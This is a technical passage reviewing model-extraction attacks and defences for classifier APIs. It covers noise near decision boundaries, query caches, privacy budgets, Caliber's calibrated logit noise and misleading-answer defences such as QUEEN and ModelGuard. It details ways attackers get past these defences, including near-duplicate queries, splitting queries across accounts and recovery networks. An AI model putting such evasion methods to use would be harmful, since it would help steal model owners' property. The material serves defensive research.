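u = (Δ/ε) · ln((1 + 4b²)/(1 − 4b²)).

For a flat boundary, this distance is the absolute value of the score w·x + β divided by the largest weight. The more frequent label gives the sign, so n + 1 distances determine the plane. At Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, an input that gets the same label 77.8% of the time is about 0.5 from the boundary. Measuring that distance to within 0.016 takes about 10,000 independent answers, and to within 0.001 about 2.5 million. A search that moves towards the boundary needs far fewer answers for the same precision. These figures are this report's own calculations and ignore the soft margin's cache.

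### Did the attack break the layer?

In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues write that the flooding attack "broke" the layer, whereas according to another survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, the layer can't protect against the attack without caching.

The second description is more accurate. Both attack papers appeared before December 2020, when Zheng and colleagues published their longer version, so they targeted the two-class layer of 2019. That layer already had a cache to block repeated queries, but Yan and colleagues don't mention it. The attack therefore defeats the layer's noise, but only with the cache removed.

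The noise was also weak. Yan and colleagues tested the layer with Δ = 1/8 and ε = 1, whereas Zheng and colleagues had used values of ε from 0.01 to 0.64. At ε = 1, the flip probability is only 16%. The majority-vote formula gives 20 repeats for 99% confidence in a label at this setting, and an exact calculation shows that nine are enough. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,840.

The extraction rate of nearly 90% that Yan and colleagues mention comes from the original line-search tests, not from flooding. The closest figure for flooding is the extraction rate of 0.88 that Li and colleagues list after 20,000 queries against the layer. Their data sets were Mushrooms, Iris and Bank. If an attacker spread 20,000 queries evenly over n + 1 inputs, where n is the number of features, each input would get 4,000 repeats for Iris, which has four features, but only about 175 for Mushrooms, which has 113.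 At ε = 1, 175 repeats are more than enough for a reliable majority answer, but at ε = 0.01 the majority would still be wrong for about one input in six.

A rate of 88% is well short of the perfect copies that Tramèr and colleagues got from undefended logistic regressions with a few dozen queries, but it shows that the layer's noise can't be relied on without the cache.

The cache protects less than it seems to, because all three versions of Zheng and colleagues' algorithm look up the exact query. An attacker can get around it by sending near-duplicates of a query. Since the attacker knows how far each one was shifted, they can fit the model to all the answers at once.

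How easy this is depends on the inputs the API accepts. If it takes flower measurements to the nearest millimetre, there are seven possible values within 3 mm of any measurement. Four measurements give 7⁴ = 2,401 neighbouring inputs, more than the 1,840 answers needed at ε = 0.01, although some of them may lie across the boundary. A form that accepts only a mushroom's listed categories is harder to exploit, because any change to the input changes a whole category, such as colour or smell. The cache is therefore a serious obstacle for some categorical data but a minor one for continuous measurements. Nobody appears to have published a test of flooding the cached layer with near-duplicates.

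### Less budget after every answer

Yan and colleagues respond with monitoring-based differential privacy. A component called the Monitor estimates in real time how much of the model the answers have revealed so far. The scheme uses that estimate to set the privacy budget, ε, of whichever noise mechanism the owner has installed. As the estimated leak grows, the scheme lowers ε, which increases the noise. The journal version is *Monitoring-Based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query Flooding-Based Model Extraction Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022).

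The Monitor has to detect a flood of queries, which some earlier monitors would miss. Zheng and colleagues describe two monitors that Kesarwani and colleagues proposed in 2018. One uses a decision tree to estimate the information gained from the answers, and the other measures how much of the input space the queries have covered. Repeating an input adds nothing to coverage, but it helps an attacker average out noise that is drawn anew for each answer.

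Once the scheme detects a leak, a smaller budget makes each further answer less useful to the attacker. In the layer's formula, the square of the bias is at most ε/8. If the attacker weights each answer by its bias, 99% confidence in one label requires a total budget of about 18 across all answers about that label. The attacker could reach this with 20 answers at ε = 1 or about 1,840 at ε = 0.01. If the budgets shrink so fast that their total never gets near 18, the label stays in doubt however many queries the attacker sends. With a constant flip probability below one half, enough queries would eventually reveal the label.

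But such a limit allows customers few useful answers. With a total of 18, the owner could give only about 18 answers at ε = 1, or fewer than 2,000 at ε = 0.01, before the answers became random. A larger total keeps the service usable for longer but also gives the attacker more information. That information can be enough to build a good replica even if no single label is certain, because the replica combines evidence from many inputs.

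The sharp edge of the original zone creates a further problem. The table shows what happens in one dimension as the budget shrinks, for an attacker who wants to locate the boundary to within 0.001 and accepts a 1% risk of failure. These new calculations use the earlier formulas, treat the budget as fixed during each attack, and assume that every answer gets its own noise.

| Budget ε | Flip probability | Queries if the attacker searches for the boundary directly | Queries if the attacker finds both edges of the zone |
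|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 52 | 880 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 98 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 475 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.465 | 4,660 | 260 |

An attacker who picks the method that needs fewer queries needs 52 at ε = 1 and 260 at ε = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth only multiplies the number of queries by five. Below about ε = 0.1, further cuts help the attacker, because more noise inside the zone makes its edges easier to recognise. An owner who wants to shrink the budget should therefore combine the scheme with the soft margin, which has no edges.

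### Gaussian noise for regression models

Li and colleagues propose a defence for linear and logistic regression called the high-dimensional Gaussian mechanism. It pools all users' queries into random groups and generates the privacy budget and the noise dynamically for different queries and their results. The allocation rule is designed to add the least noise in each dimension that still gives the desired level of privacy.

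The ordinary Gaussian mechanism shows why an uneven allocation can reduce the total noise. Suppose the service releases several numbers together. Let sᵢ be the largest change in number i that the noise has to hide, and σᵢ² the variance of the noise added to it. The strength of the guarantee depends on the sum

Σ sᵢ²/σᵢ²,

with a smaller sum meaning more privacy. For a fixed value of this sum, the total variance is lowest when each σᵢ² is proportional to sᵢ. If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.2 and the sum has to equal 1, the best variances are 1.2 and 0.24. Equal noise on both numbers would need a variance of 1.04 each, so the uneven allocation lowers the total from 2.08 to 1.44, or by 31%. This is a textbook calculation meant to illustrate the principle, and the published rule is more elaborate.

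Dividing the noise well among the dimensions doesn't by itself stop an attacker from averaging it out. If the noise always has standard deviation σ, averaging r independent answers reduces it to σ/√r. To resist flooding, the noise has to grow quickly as the answers accumulate.

Suppose the noise in the first answer has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the standard deviation increases in proportion to the square root of the number of answers so far. An attacker who repeats a query 10,000 times and averages the answers, giving the less noisy ones more weight, can still get an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the noise instead increases in proportion to the number of answers, even infinitely many repeats only reduce the estimate's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.08. But the hundredth answer has a standard deviation of 10 on a score that runs from 0 to 1, which makes it useless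 to any customer. To avoid this, the mechanism must add the extra noise only to the attacker's queries or to repeats of the same query.

Li and colleagues report about 50% protection against the flooding attack and an accuracy of about 86%. How much the defence reduces accuracy depends on how accurate the model was without it. If that was 95%, a drop to 86% would nearly triple the errors.

### Several accounts and busy services

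Any scheme that adjusts the noise based on past queries needs a rule for whose queries to count. Counting each account separately protects honest customers from the effects of one another's queries, but attackers can then split their queries among many accounts. Yan and colleagues leave this problem open.

An attacker can keep the noise lower by spreading queries over several accounts. As an illustration, suppose the budget starts at ε = 1 and falls by one part in 100,000 with each answer, a simpler rule than the one Yan and colleagues use. A single account that sends 460,000 queries lowers its budget to 0.01 and raises its flip probability to 46.5%. If the attacker spreads the same queries over 100 accounts, each sends 4,600 and ends with a budget of about 0.95 and a flip probability of no more than 17%. Charging for accounts or checking identities would make this harder, but the noise itself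 would offer no further protection.

The alternative is to count everyone's queries together. In the scheme that Yan and colleagues describe, the remaining budget falls with every answer, whether or not the customer is honest. Under the illustrative rule, a service that answers 50,000 queries a day would reach ε = 0.01 in about nine days, even without an attacker. If 20% of customers' queries fall in the zone, the share of answers that the layer leaves unchanged would drop from 96.8% to 90.7%. That share can't fall below 90%, because the sharply bounded layer never alters answers outside the zone, whereas a mechanism that adds noise to every answer has no such floor.

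A shared count also lets anyone spoil the service cheaply. At Amazon's old price, a competitor could use up the budget with 460,000 queries for $46. The owner could restore the budget at regular intervals, but attackers would keep the answers from earlier periods and could add more until the owner replaced the model.

Zheng and colleagues had raised the same difficulty in 2019 to argue for their layer and against monitoring. They wrote that because customers may collude, a monitor has to consider all queries together, which leads to many false alarms and eventually to "the early termination of service". A scheme that only adds noise doesn't need to cut off any customers, but its answers can deteriorate until customers leave.

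Counting all customers' queries together overstates the danger unless all the customers pool their answers. If 1,000 customers each send 1,000 queries, the service has released a million answers, and anyone who had them all could probably train a good replica. But if only one customer is an attacker, that attacker has 1,000 answers, and the shared count is a thousand times too high. Counting each account separately understates the danger when accounts collude, because it treats 1,000 colluding accounts as 1,000 small users.

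The random groups in the high-dimensional Gaussian mechanism mix everyone's queries, so opening more accounts doesn't alone reduce the noise an attacker gets. But if the mechanism doesn't keep track of repeats across groups, copies of a query that land in different groups get independent noise, and the attacker can average them as before. Grouping may also delay replies. If a service receives ten queries a minute and waits until it has a group of 100, the first customer in each group waits about ten minutes.

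Combining the budget with a cache would remove some of the harm to honest customers. Returning a stored answer to a repeated query reveals nothing new, so the owner needn't count it against the budget. Customers who often send the same inputs would then use little of their budget, while an attacker's near-duplicates would each still count. But honest customers who send many different records would still look much like a patient attacker.

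## Noise on scores, which changes labels mainly near the boundary

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for APIs that return scores, in which only suspicious accounts receive noisier answers. A separate system has to flag those accounts. Caliber then adds noise of the same strength to the scores for every query they send, regardless of how close the input is to the decision boundary. The predicted class still changes most often near the boundary, because the top scores there are nearly equal and a little noise can reverse their order.

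### Why near ties flip first

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Caliber adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each logit before the softmax.

Suppose there are two classes and the leader is ahead by a gap of m. The label flips if the runner-up's noise exceeds the leader's by more than m. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the flip probability is

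Φ(−m/(σ√2)).

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the gap between the two highest logits for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The gap was below 0.7 for a tenth of the inputs, below 5.5 for half of them and below 15 for nine tenths. (Their own defence uses the gap to limit how much it alters the scores, so that the top label never changes.) With σ = 2, the two-class formula gives these flip probabilities:

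| Gap m | m/(σ√2) | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 5.5 | 1.94 | 2.6% |
| 15 | 5.30 | less than one in ten million |

When the gap m is small, the flip probability is close to 1/2 − m/(2σ√π). This is again the straight-line case, κ = 2, in which an attacker who sees only labels needs about 100 times as many queries to find each extra decimal place of the boundary's position.

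With more classes, the leader has to stay ahead of all its rivals at once. If it leads class j by gⱼ, the label survives with probability

∫ φ(u) Πⱼ Φ(gⱼ/σ + u) du,

where φ is the normal density and u is the leader's own noise in units of σ. For a given u, each factor is the chance that one rival stays behind, and the integral averages over u. The result falls steadily from 1 without noise towards 1/K for very strong noise, where K is the number of classes.

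Many weak rivals can together flip a label more often than one strong rival. If all 99 rivals in a 100-class model trail the top class by 5.5, the flip probability at σ = 2 is about 41%, compared with 2.6% for a single rival at that distance. Strong noise therefore also flips labels far from the boundary. In one of Caliber's tests on CIFAR-100, the noise flipped 72.8% of labels in the fifth of inputs with the smallest gaps and 42.6% overall. This implies a flip rate of about 35% in the other four fifths, which accounted for two thirds of all flips. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, the noise flipped 59.8% of labels in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 39.1% overall.

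The noise comes from *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used it to let owners sell cheaper, less accurate tiers of one model. According to the paper's theorem, the probability that the noise preserves the whole ranking of classes is the product of the two-class terms for neighbouring classes. Caliber treats this product as an approximation, which is correct because neighbouring gaps share a noise draw. For three tied classes the product is 1/4, but the true probability is 1/6 because all six orderings are equally likely. The integral above avoids this error.

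### Setting the noise from a target

The same σ can affect two models very differently. On ImageNet, noise of 2.27 reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy from 75.8% to 51.0%, while a higher noise level of 2.89 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.9% to 70.0%.

Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to the model's typical gap. The owner runs the model on about 2,000 validation inputs and takes the median gap between the two highest logits, S. The normalised noise is

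v = σ²/S².

For a model with a median gap of 5.5, σ = 2 gives v = 0.13. A model with a median gap of 14.4, which Ullah and Khojasteh measured for a CIFAR-10 classifier, needs σ = 5.2 to reach the same v.

The owner can simulate different noise levels on the stored logits and fit a curve to the resulting accuracy. Let A₀ be the accuracy without noise, A the accuracy with it, and Ã = (A − 1/K)/(A₀ − 1/K) the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains. The curve is

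Ã = c + (1 − c)/(1 + (v/v₅₀)^p),

where v₅₀ is the noise level at which the curve is halfway down, p its steepness and c a small floor. To hit a target, the owner inverts it:

σ² = S² · v₅₀ · ((1 − Ã)/(Ã − c))^(1/p).

An owner who wants to set a target for utility instead of accuracy can solve the integral numerically, because it gives utility exactly. This method hit targets between 60% and 90% with an average relative error of 0.08%. The owner needs the fitted curve only for accuracy, because noise sometimes corrects a mistake.

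As with the earlier defences, accuracy falls less than utility. In the CIFAR-100 test with a 42.6% flip rate, the noise was set to keep 75% of the model's accuracy, but utility was only 57.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested the calibration on 34 combinations of model and data set: eight language models on MMLU, a vision-language model on illustrated science questions, and 25 combinations of an image classifier with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. With a separate curve for each model, the measured accuracy differed from its target by an average of 1.4% for the language models, 0.6% for the vision-language model and 1.1% for the image classifiers. The largest error was 5.0%. These are relative errors, so a 1.1% error on a target of 50% accuracy is about half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of roughly one point for 2,000 test inputs.

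An owner with many models can also fit one curve per task and measure only S for each new model. With this method, the average error for a model left out of the fit was 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% on MMLU. Dividing by the median gap makes typical near ties comparable across models, but two models with the same median gap can still differ in how far their other classes score below the top one.

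### The cost of cleaning one input's scores

If Caliber draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can repeat a query and average the replies. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well this or any other method can work for a single input. Whatever an attacker computes from M replies, the mean squared error per logit is at least σ²/M for some possible set of clean logits. Dividing by S² turns this into a normalised noise level of v/M, so reducing the noise from v to a usable level v′ takes at least

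M ≥ v/v′

queries. Cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, for example, takes 16 queries for each input.

The bound is called minimax because it concerns the best method for the attacker when the clean logits are the least favourable ones. The proof first notes that the average of the replies contains everything they reveal about the logits. It then supposes that each clean logit was itself drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance τ². The best possible estimate in that case has an average squared error of

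τ²σ²/(Mτ² + σ²).

The worst-case error is at least this average. As τ grows, meaning the attacker knows less beforehand, the expression rises toward σ²/M. Simply averaging the replies gives an error of exactly σ²/M, so no method has a better worst case.

The attacker may not need scores that precise. With σ = 2, a single reply has the right label 97.4% of the time when the scores of two classes differ by 5.5. When they differ by 0.7, the attacker needs to average the scores over 89 repeats to identify the higher-scoring class with 99% confidence. If the API returns only labels, the majority-vote formula gives 241 repeats.

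Caliber can also generate the noise from a seed that depends on the input, so a repeated query gets the same reply. This has the same effect and weakness as cached noise but needs no storage.

### Replicas learn from many inputs at once

The bound covers only what the replies about one input reveal about that same input, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn by combining replies about different inputs. In the one-feature model from the beginning, the logit gap between the classes is the straight line 6x − 4. With σ = 2, each reply gives this gap with a typical error of 2.8. An attacker who sends 10,000 different inputs, evenly spread between 0 and 1, can fit a line through the replies. The line places the boundary to within about 0.005 and gives the clean gap at any input with a typical error of less than 0.06. Reaching that precision by repetition would take about 2,500 queries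 for each input.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe a lower bound for extraction as an open problem. They instead measured the effect on replicas. Their target was a ResNet-110 network trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images, and the attacker queried it once with each of the other 25,000 images. The attacker trained three replicas to match the returned probabilities, which is called knowledge distillation. The table shows percentage accuracy on separate test images, for noise set to preserve different shares of the target's accuracy.

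| Model | No noise | 95% preserved | 85% preserved | 75% preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answers | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-56 replica | 59.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-110 replica | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| VGG-16 replica | 60.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 51.5 |

At the strongest setting, the answers lost 16.8 points of accuracy and the replicas lost between 8.6 and 10.8. As with the boundary layer, the replicas were more accurate than the answers they learned from. A customer whose account the detector flags by mistake therefore loses more accuracy than the attacker does. Whether the defence is worth using depends largely on how often that happens, which the tests don't measure because they don't include a detector.

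The language-model test used Qwen2.5-7B as the target and three smaller Qwen models as replicas. Training on 12,042 answers without noise improved the replicas' accuracy on MMLU by 3.1 to 7.0 points. At the 75% setting, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points, while the other two became slightly worse. Those two had started at 59.0% and 64.2%, and only 53.1% of the noisy answers were right, so the attacker was training them on answers worse than their own. The defence is most effective against attackers who already have a good model.

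Averaging repeated queries restored the image replica's accuracy almost completely when the defence drew fresh noise for each query. In a separate run at the 75% setting, accuracy was 50.0% with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, compared with 60.5% without a defence. Sending 16 queries for each of 25,000 images would cost $40 at Amazon's old price, compared with $2.50 for one query per image. With seeded noise, 16 exact repeats left the accuracy at 50.3%.

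Wang and colleagues say that near-duplicates would be "strictly more expensive" than repeats, but they report no test of this. If the seed depends on the exact image, slightly changing one pixel gets a new draw of the noise, and the query costs the same as a repeat.

Returning only labels makes the noise harder to remove. When noise reduced the accuracy of the returned labels to about 47%, a replica trained on one label per image reached 44.9%. Training on the majority label from 64 repeated queries per image raised this to 56.0%, slightly less than four repeats achieved with scores.

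All of these attackers used images or questions of the same kind as the target's own data, and none chose its queries actively. Wang and colleagues doubt that choosing uncertain inputs would help, because the noise flips the most labels on those inputs. Their argument is good if the attacker sees only labels. But the noise on the logits is equally strong everywhere, so an attacker who reads the scores gets no worse information near the boundary than elsewhere. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that conclusions about such defences depend on how fully the attacker uses the powers that the test allows. Caliber's replica results therefore show what these attackers achieved, but others might do better.

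### Adding noise only when confidence is low

Other defences use the model's confidence to decide which answers to alter. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to the probabilities only if the highest one is at or below a threshold θ. This defence needs a single run of the model, whereas the boundary layer's corner check can take hundreds.

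Their defence is meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. An attacker who sees only labels often uses line search to find a point on the boundary, then queries slightly shifted copies of it to learn which way to move. In tests on 100 images with θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the defence cut the success rates of four such attacks on ImageNet classifiers from 90–100% to zero. The classifiers lost 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy.

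An input can be near the boundary even when the model's highest probability is above the threshold θ. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44, the input is almost on the boundary between them, but a threshold of 0.3 doesn't change the answer. When only two classes compete, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so θ has to be above 0.5 to cover every such boundary. At thresholds over 0.6, the ImageNet classifiers lost close to 5 points. The lower threshold may have worked in the tests because the attacks passed through blends of two photos that didn't strongly resemble any class.

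The success against adversarial examples carries over only partly to extraction. Both kinds of attacker may use line search, and false labels disrupt it in the same way. But many adversarial-example attacks also depend on tiny differences between scores, which extraction doesn't require. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021), an earlier paper that adds noise to every answer, reports that the small input shifts used in such attacks changed a digit classifier's probabilities by only 0.000005 on average. Noise of 0.01 is 2,000 times as large, and averaging it down to the size of that change takes about eight million pairs of queries. An attacker who wants to copy the model can compare distant inputs, whose probabilities may differ by 0.8, so the same noise hardly matters.

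A noise-tolerant search also weakens the protection against line search. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Aithal and Li stopped, assumes that all labels are correct. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) replaced its line search with one that estimates the boundary's position and the noise level together, much as the belief search does. On handwritten digits with 10% of labels flipped, HopSkipJump's typical alteration was six times as large as without noise, while PopSkipJump's stayed the same size. PopSkipJump needed about 37% more queries than HopSkipJump. Aithal and Li tested their defence against larger query budgets and different step sizes, but not against a search that models the noise.

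A confidence threshold leaves a larger gap when the API returns scores, because all answers above the threshold are exact. The one-feature model's confidence is 0.982 at x = 0 and 0.881 at x = 1. Both are above even a threshold of 0.7, so the attacker can still solve for the boundary with two queries. Caliber closes this gap by adding noise to confident answers too. Aithal and Li leave out attacks that begin by training a replica, so their results don't show how well the threshold would protect a more complex model from copying.

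Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, did build a confidence threshold against extraction, but for a different reason. They assume that the attacker lacks suitable data and sends unrelated or artificial images, about which the model tends to be unsure. When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the API switches to the answers of a second model trained to be wrong. The defence reduced a flower classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, and the attacker's replica reached only 14.3%. With an earlier defence that altered every answer and reduced the classifier's accuracy by the same amount, the replica reached 63.6%.

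These wrong answers aren't random, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that an attacker could discard the low-confidence answers and train only on the rest. They suggest reshaping the probabilities so both models look equally confident. They expect the attacker to need many more queries in any case, since few unrelated images get a true answer. But an attacker who has real photos of the same flowers gets true answers to most queries, because the model is confident about them.

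## Image classifiers and attackers who do not probe the boundary

An attacker who has suitable photos can copy a flower classifier without looking for its decision boundary. Many attacks on image classifiers work this way. The attacker collects or generates a large number of images, sends them to the API and trains a replica on the answers. Noise near the boundary hinders such an attack only if enough of the images fall there and training can't average out the wrong labels.

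### Where the images come from

Orekondy and colleagues introduced the Knockoff Nets attack in 2019. The attacker sends the target photos from a large public collection, many of which show things that were not in the target's training data. Tang, Dai and colleagues ran this attack in *ModelGuard* (2024), using 50,000 photos against undefended networks that return scores. On Caltech256, which has photos in 256 object categories, the target classified 85.7% of test images correctly and the replica 83.0%. On CUB200, which covers 200 kinds of bird, the figures were 82.2% and 71.3%, and on CIFAR-10 they were 93.7% and 87.3%. At Amazon's old price, the 50,000 queries would cost $5.

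The same experiments included JBDA-TR, an attack that moves images towards the replica's own decision boundary. It starts with 1,000 real images and uses the replica's gradients to push them towards other classes. Its replicas reached 63.2% on Caltech256, 28.5% on CUB200 and 75.5% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is uneven because this attacker starts with a fiftieth as many real images, but moving them towards the boundary didn't make up for having fewer.

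Zheng and colleagues tested their layer on image networks using ActiveThief, an attack that also draws on public photos but can prioritize those the current replica is least certain about. Xiao, Hu and colleagues retested ActiveThief on CIFAR-10 in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), with a pool of 50,000 photos. The replica agreed with the target on 83.5% of test images. The attacker ended up sending the whole pool, so this result doesn't show whether choosing uncertain images helps.

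Data-free attacks need no photos. In two of them, DFME and MAZE, the attacker trains a generator network to produce images on which the replica's outputs differ from the target's, while training the replica to match the target on those images. The attacker can't compute the target's gradients, so MAZE estimates them from how the target's scores respond to small changes in the input.

All this takes many queries. Xiao and colleagues allowed 50 million queries for CIFAR-10, which would cost $5,000 at Amazon's old price. With that budget, DFME's replica agreed with the target on 91.4% of test images and MAZE's on 68.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DFME reached only 58.6% with 10 million queries, while ActiveThief reached 78.1% with a pool of 100,000 images.

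### Which queries are useful

These results measure the quality of the replicas, not how many queries fell near the target's boundary. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined more directly which images are useful. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and images of the same class cluster together in feature space. Classifiers trained on images near the cluster centres performed better than classifiers trained on images far from them.

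Misclassified test images lay far from the centres, so peripheral images are probably closer to the boundary on average, although distance from a centre is not the same as margin. If so, the finding is the opposite of what we would expect from the defenders' premise. One likely reason is that a few boundary points are enough to fix a linear classifier's plane, whereas a network also has to learn what a typical member of each class looks like, and borderline images are poor examples of that.

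Data-free attacks may still query near the boundary without a line search. Images that the replica and the target label differently lie between the two models' boundaries, so as the replica improves, these images are confined to thinner strips along the target's boundary. But an attacker who sees scores can also train the generator to produce images that both models label the same with different confidence, and these can be anywhere. The share of queries near the boundary therefore depends on how the attacker measures disagreement and how far the attack has progressed.

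If an attacker has realistic photos of the same kind as the users' inputs, the layer changes the same share of answers for the attacker as for the users. That share is 9.3% at ε = 0.01 if a fifth of the inputs fall in the zone. The attacker only needs the answers to be right on the whole, while a user depends on each one. Concentrating the noise near the boundary gives the defender no advantage over this attacker, because the attacker's queries fall in the zone no more often than the users' do.

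### Training on wrong labels

Whether 9.3% of wrong labels matters depends on how the replica learns. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, each image changes the replica's scores in proportion to

y − p,

where p is the replica's predicted probability for a class and y is 1 if the API returned that class and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 1,000 similar images lie in the zone between cats and dogs, and all are cats according to the target. The layer returns "cat" for about 535 of them and "dog" for 465. If the replica treats these images alike, the two sets of labels pull in opposite directions and balance when p reaches 53.5% for cat. The replica then labels all 1,000 images correctly. By chance, the dogs would outnumber the cats in only about one such group in 80.

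With fewer similar images, chance matters more. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for long enough, so the attacker may do better by stopping training early.

A different measure of error can help. The absolute error for a label k is 2(1 − pₖ). With two classes and a flip probability of ρ, its average over the noise is

(1 − 2ρ) · (error on the true label) + 2ρ.

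The second term doesn't depend on the replica, so below ρ = 1/2 the same prediction minimises the expected loss on the noisy labels as on the true ones. The factor 1 − 2ρ, which also appears in Manwani and Sastry's theorem, equals 0.07 at ρ = 0.465, so an image in the zone influences training only 7% as much as one outside. Absolute error is lowest when the replica assigns the more frequent label a probability of 100%, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at 53.5%, where a small error can change which label ranks first. However, networks often learn slowly with absolute error.

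Attackers can also correct for the noise explicitly. If the replica gives "cat" a probability of p, the layer should return "cat" with probability

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p).

The attacker fits this value to the answers instead of p itself, so the replica can assign "cat" a probability of 1 for an image and still predict that 46.5% of the answers will be "dog". The correction should apply only in the zone, which an attacker who knows Δ could locate approximately by running the corner check on the replica.

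These are standard techniques for noisy labels, but the image-classifier tests give little evidence of how well they would work against boundary noise. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers use cross-entropy or a similar loss. Tang and colleagues include S4L, an attack that also trains the replica to recognise how far an image has been rotated, which doesn't depend on the API's answers. Against a defence that deliberately distorts the scores, this extra task lowered the replica's accuracy on CUB200 from 49.9% to 43.5%.

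### Recovering the original answers

Other attackers clean the API's answers before training on them. *Neural Honeytrace*, a 2025 paper on watermarking, describes this as adding a recovery function between the API and the training. It gives the example of the smoothing attack, in which the attacker queries the API with several altered copies of each image and averages the answers.

Smoothing resembles the near-duplicate attack on the boundary layer's cache, since a rotated or shifted photo doesn't match the stored one, so each copy gets separate noise. At ε = 0.01, a single answer from the zone is right 53.5% of the time. A majority of 21 copies would be right about 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 76%. This new calculation assumes that all the copies stay in the zone and on the same side of the boundary. Copies that leave the zone on the correct side get exact labels,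 which helps the attacker more.

Tang and colleagues tested smoothing against an API that returns only correct labels. It raised the replica's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3% on CUB200 and from 83.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10. Small shifts change the label of an image near the boundary but not of one far from it, so averaging the labels of shifted copies restores some of the missing information about confidence. The implementation matters a lot, though. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, smoothing produced a replica with 87.9% accuracy in the *ModelGuard* tests but only 65.4% in the *QUEEN* tests.

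A more elaborate attack comes from Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*. It has four steps:

1. Classifiers trained on the outputs of known defences identify which one the API is using.
2. The attacker trains small shadow models and applies the same defence to their scores. This gives pairs of clean and altered scores.
3. A generative network learns from these pairs to turn altered scores back into clean ones.
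4. The attacker passes the API's answers through this network and trains the replica on the result.

Tang and colleagues replace the generative network with a lookup table. Their attacker takes many possible clean score vectors, applies the defence to each and stores the results. When an answer arrives, the attacker finds all the stored clean vectors that produce nearly the same answer and averages them. With a complete table, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. To keep the table manageable, the researchers sampled only vectors near the true clean scores, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The results are therefore better read as a worst case for the defender than as a forecast of real attacks.

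Both attacks rely on the defences altering each score vector in a fixed, reproducible way. They can't reverse a random label flip, because the best estimate of the original label from a single returned label is the returned label itself. Tang and colleagues exclude randomised defences from their analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries could repeat each query and average the replies, but this works only if the defence draws new noise for each repeat.

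### Answers chosen to mislead the replica

Random errors in a classifier's scores partly cancel when an attacker trains a replica on them, so several defences choose errors that add up instead. Prediction poisoning (Orekondy et al., 2020) alters the scores to turn the replica's training step as far as possible from its proper direction. The defender limits the size of the change and usually keeps the top class, in which case a user who needs only the label is unaffected.

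*QUEEN* tries to reverse the training step completely. If the clean score is y and the replica currently predicts p, the defender returns 2p − y. The step then becomes

(2p − y) − p = −(y − p).

Suppose the target gives "dog" a score of 0.9 and the replica gives it 0.6. A clean answer would pull the replica up by 0.3, while a false answer of 0.3 pulls it down by the same amount. The defender can't see the replica, so Chen and colleagues estimate its scores, p, with shadow models. The formula can produce negative scores, so the API returns the valid set of probabilities closest in direction to the formula's output.

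The defence applies this reversal near the centres of the clusters, where the boundary layer would not alter any answers. The API returns the model's true answers until a user's queries have covered a set share of a class's central region, then returns false answers to new queries there. For peripheral images, it alters the features until the image is about to change class and returns the resulting scores.

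On CIFAR-10, a replica trained on these answers as given was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. D-DAE raised that to 78.2%, and discarding the scores and keeping only the top label raised it to 81.2%. The best attack, based on the lookup table, reached 84.2%, 3.2 points below the 87.4% reached without a defence. Users' accuracy fell by almost as much, 2.7 points, from 92.7% to 90.0%.

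Adaptive misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, uses a confidence threshold to detect unfamiliar images, not images near the boundary. But confidence is also low for familiar images halfway between two classes, so the owner also trains the model on unrelated images to make low confidence a better sign of unfamiliarity. The defence still lowered users' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points on the four data sets that Tang and colleagues used.

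*ModelGuard* has two versions. ModelGuard-W chooses the most misleading scores within a distance limit, assuming the attacker won't try to recover the clean scores. ModelGuard-S discards information so that nobody can recover it. For each class, the API keeps an ordered list of score vectors it has returned before. It returns the first one within a chosen distance of the clean scores, where distance is the sum of the differences over all classes. If none is close enough, it returns the clean scores and adds them to the list.

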